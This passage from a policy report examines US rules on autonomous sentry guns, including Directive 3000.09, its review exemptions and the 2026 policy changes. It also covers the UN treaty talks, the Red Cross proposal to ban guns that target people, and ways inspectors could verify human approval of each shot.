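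Testing can reveal frequent faults, such as a tracker that jumps from one person to another or a control panel that confuses tired soldiers. Rare errors are likely to be missed because finding them takes an enormous number of trials. The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests when the software changes, but it sets no maximum error rate. Developers have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", so officials would still have to decide whether the rate was acceptable even if testers measured it exactly.

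The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of American operations. An operator who mistakes a farmer for a fighter and approves the shot arguably did intend to hit that man. An army that reads the definition this way could leave such mistakes, which human approval is supposed to prevent, out of its statistics.

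Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when soldiers may use force. They can require that a gun stay in approval mode or be shut down during the harvest. But the gun's software can't follow a written order until somebody turns it into settings, and that person may make a mistake or never hear that the order has changed. Armies usually keep these rules secret so that enemies can't exploit them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them.

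Logs could settle many disputes about who fired. A useful log would store the picture the operator saw, the software's label, the control mode, the software version, and the times of the alert and the approval. The directive requires technology that "relevant personnel" can audit, but does not specifically require a gun to record who approved each shot. Newer Pentagon rules may help trace faulty updates. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, since September 2026 a person has had to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, and developers have had to record the AI models they use to write or test code. These records cover how the software was made, so they would not replace a log of what the gun did.

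Investigators can combine logs with witness accounts, as they did after the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. They are less likely to hear about a stranger who dies on the far side of a fence, where they may have no access to the body or the family. A near miss may leave nothing to investigate. The armed forces usually investigate themselves and decide how much to publish.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" demands

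Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, according to CSIS's think-tank commentary *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and the 2023 version doesn't either. A commander can exercise judgement by choosing where and when to switch a gun on, without anyone approving each shot.

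The directive attaches some practical requirements to this vague phrase. The controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself, report the system's status, and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained.

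Clearer controls might have helped the Patriot crews in Iraq, who followed an order to ready their launchers without realising that a missile would fire immediately. Such controls would do less to protect a farmer in a closed zone, because a gun could meet all these design requirements even if a commander deliberately set it to shoot everyone there until dawn. Only the law, the rules of engagement or a senior official's refusal could prevent this.

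Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revised directive made a vague review process clear without imposing major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The directive added a flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews. These changes make the rules easier to follow, but the rules still allow developers to build a gun that fires by itself.

### How an approval step can avoid senior review

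Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before soldiers can use the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to people who are not targets.

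Whether a gun turret needs this review depends on its target and on who selects it.

| How the turret works | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|
| Fires at people only after an operator selects them | Not required |
| Fires at people by itself while an operator watches | Required |
| Fires at incoming drones by itself, under supervision, to protect a staffed base or a vehicle with people on board | Not required |
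| Has an automatic mode against people that its owner does not intend to use | Unclear |

The exemption for drones covers defence against time-critical attacks and attacks by many drones at once. It applies only to weapons that target objects, so an army could not use it for a gun that automatically shoots people approaching the same base. Other exemptions cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles against objects, and weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects. The directive does not apply to mines.

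A turret with an approval step can avoid the review because the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. Its software may find people, track them, rank them and decide when to fire, as long as an operator selects the individual target. Some such exemption is necessary, because otherwise officials would have to review every missile that steers itself towards a target a pilot has chosen. But this exemption treats an operator who approved the software's suggestion the same as one who found the target personally, and experiments show that people who are unsure often accept a machine's judgement.

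The unclear case matters most for turrets such as the Super aEgis II, whose automatic modes are optional settings. Under the directive's main rule, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs senior approval. But the exemption covers weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended" to work autonomously, and the flow chart exempts a weapon that its owner intends to use only semi-autonomously. An armed service that wanted to avoid the review could argue that nobody planned to use the automatic setting. That reading is weaker because it would make the rule on dual-mode weapons almost meaningless. Bullfrog is harder to classify because its maker says software protections stop it from engaging people without human oversight.

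Commanders who later want to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that needs senior approval must get that approval first. Switching a turret to automatic fire against people without it would therefore break the rules, but the rules can be enforced only if someone notices the switch. The working group advises on whether a weapon needs review when one of the armed services or agencies asks, and all its members are government employees or serving officers. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to make clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official would not tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the 2012 process.

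The deputy secretary of defense may also lawfully waive the requirement for senior review and approval in cases of urgent military need. A base under repeated attack could well qualify, and its crew would then first use the gun's automatic mode in the conditions where a mistake is hardest to notice.

### Changes in Washington since 2025

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the directive's 2023 text may no longer be the latest. One of the memorandum's stated aims is the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Officials could use that aim to justify either tighter or looser control of a gun's automatic mode.

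The Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests that its planners are considering looser human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, reports that the military revised the doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. In the revision, the military foresees systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors, says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is the department's account of its current practice, and Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

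The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic testing and approves test plans for major programmes and others chosen for oversight. A turret bought through a small contract might not need the director's approval for its test plan, though the service buying it would still have to test it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff.

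In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo still calls for legal reviews. It drops an earlier line about how officials would coordinate a review before fielding, but this does not prove that the review is no longer required. There is a good case for speed, since drones already threaten bases. However, the memo has officials record only the risk of waiting, even though a turret bought to shoot down drones may also be able to aim at people.

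Hegseth is also changing who buys and runs these weapons. In mid-2026 he created the post of manager for uncrewed systems, which reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He then proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with some of the powers of a military service, to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The 2023 directive gives most design and testing duties to the existing services and agencies, so an update would need to settle which of those duties the new command takes on.

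Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a committee vote in July, but committee approval alone does not make the rules law.

A supplier can also try to limit how an army uses its product. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use it in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that such models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), NSPM-11 now orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Claude is a general-purpose model, not one of the small detectors that find people in a thermal image, so the dispute has little direct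 effect on today's sentry guns. But a maker that would sell a turret only if the buyer agreed never to switch on automatic fire might now find it harder to get an American contract.

### What other governments have said

About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons at the November 2026 conference in Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A government's position on a treaty is weak evidence of how it configures its own guns.

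| Country | Reported position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Has adopted a policy on responsible AI | Whether a border gun may ever fire without approval |
| Israel | Opposes binding rules | Whether the Jaguar may fire by itself, and when |
| Ukraine | Supports or would accept a new protocol | Whether its robots may fire after losing their link |
| Russia | Opposes binding rules | What limits it sets for its own weapons |
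| China | Publicly supported a ban in 2018 | Guns outside its very narrow definition |
| United Kingdom | In 2022, had no armed autonomous aircraft and no plans for any | Guns on the ground |

Hepworth and colleagues describe several policies, including South Korea's, as generally calling for AI that is ethical, traceable and governable. Officers could cite these principles to support either human approval or an automatic mode that somebody can switch off.

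China supported a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. To count as unacceptable, a weapon had to meet several criteria, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could expand its own abilities by learning. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible. Armies have little reason to want a weapon they cannot stop, and the ban would still allow a sentry gun that its operators could switch off.

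The British statement that Lundgren and Wood quote comes from a document on air power, so it can't be taken as a promise about turrets or ground robots.

LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Ukraine's position is the most surprising, because the country uses armed robots every day and its manufacturers want to automate them further. Its rules already leave the shot to an operator, so a treaty might be little burden today. The burden would grow if Russian jamming made it harder to keep an operator in control of the shot.

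### The talks in New York and Geneva

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that called for negotiations on an instrument. These votes show wide support but are not binding. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that nearly all the others want.

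The government experts' 2026 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon covers only systems that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this is still too broad, because an interceptor that aims only at missiles can kill people with falling debris. The definition might also exclude a sentry gun that fires pepper spray or rubber bullets by itself, although police could use one against a crowd.

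Hepworth and colleagues note that the talks have also replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase can cover both a missile interceptor, where there are only seconds to react, and a border gun, where there is half an hour. It also resembles the American wording and has the same weakness, because each army could decide for itself what is appropriate in its context.

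The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that November's review conference open negotiations on a binding agreement. Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. Russia's objections to the procedure had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Advocates also blamed the United States for the weaker result, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

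Under the resulting two-year mandate, the experts can also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the outcome disappointing but said it could have been much worse. That seems fair, because the mandate allows drafting to begin but lets any opponent block the result.

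Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments used such talks to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters could finish a treaty faster without the countries that object, but South Korea and Israel, the two best-known makers of border sentry guns, have not joined the mine ban.

### The proposal to ban guns that target people

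The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict and those that directly target humans. States would restrict other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. The ban would cover using a turret's automatic mode against people, even if the turret rarely made mistakes. The treaty would still allow guns that fire only with a person's real approval, and supervised guns that shoot down drones away from people.

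The Red Cross worries that users cannot foresee exactly whom an autonomous weapon will attack, or when and where, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit these weapons. A treaty could reduce the number that companies make and sell, though it would not stop a criminal from building one.

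States that oppose a new treaty reply that existing law already governs these weapons. They are correct, and that law already forbids an army to shoot farmers. The United States has also argued in Geneva that automation can protect civilians by making attacks more precise. This argument works well for aiming software but is weaker for a sentry gun that chooses its own human targets, because the gun can accurately hit the wrong person.

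Military necessity is a more serious objection. In a mass assault, a gun that needs approval may fire too late, and the ban has no exception for emergencies. Supporters of the ban can answer that such an exception would require makers to keep the automatic mode in every gun, which would make the ban much easier to break. A country that gave up automatic fire would also need some assurance that its enemy had done the same.

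### What an inspector could verify

Suppose a country promises to keep its border guns in approval mode and lets foreign inspectors visit. The inspectors could count the guns and ask the crew to demonstrate that a gun waits for a command. The demonstration would be good evidence about that gun on that day, but after the inspectors left, somebody could change a setting without changing how the gun looks.

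Inspectors could also check the software by using a computer to calculate a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the program. If the code matches that of a version they examined earlier, the program is almost certainly the same. But an army has good reason to fear that foreigners who examine its targeting software will find ways to fool it. The settings may also be stored separately from the program, in which case the code would not reveal changes to them, and the army could install a different program after the check.

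A physical barrier would be easier to trust. Designers could put a switch in the firing circuit that stays open until a person closes it, and inspectors could seal it so that tampering would be visible. This works best when the operator sits close to the gun and a cable runs directly from the button to the switch. With a radio link, the switch has to respond to an electronic signal, and inspectors would need to confirm that only the operator's button can send it. The barrier would reassure outsiders because it removes the automatic mode, but some armies want to keep that mode for a major attack and may refuse the barrier.

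Inspectors could also use protected logs to compare the number of rounds fired with the number of approvals, and to see how long operators took to decide. If an operator approved every alert within a second, the human check was probably a formality, even though no gun had broken the rule. A country could hand over the logs after several months to avoid revealing its current patrols. Gaps in the logs would not prove cheating, but the owner would have to explain them.

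None of these methods would find a gun its owner had hidden, and no log can show whether an operator really thought about the person on the screen. An inspector could still establish with some confidence that a particular gun had not fired without approval over the past six months, but it would be much harder to show that the gun could not do so in future.
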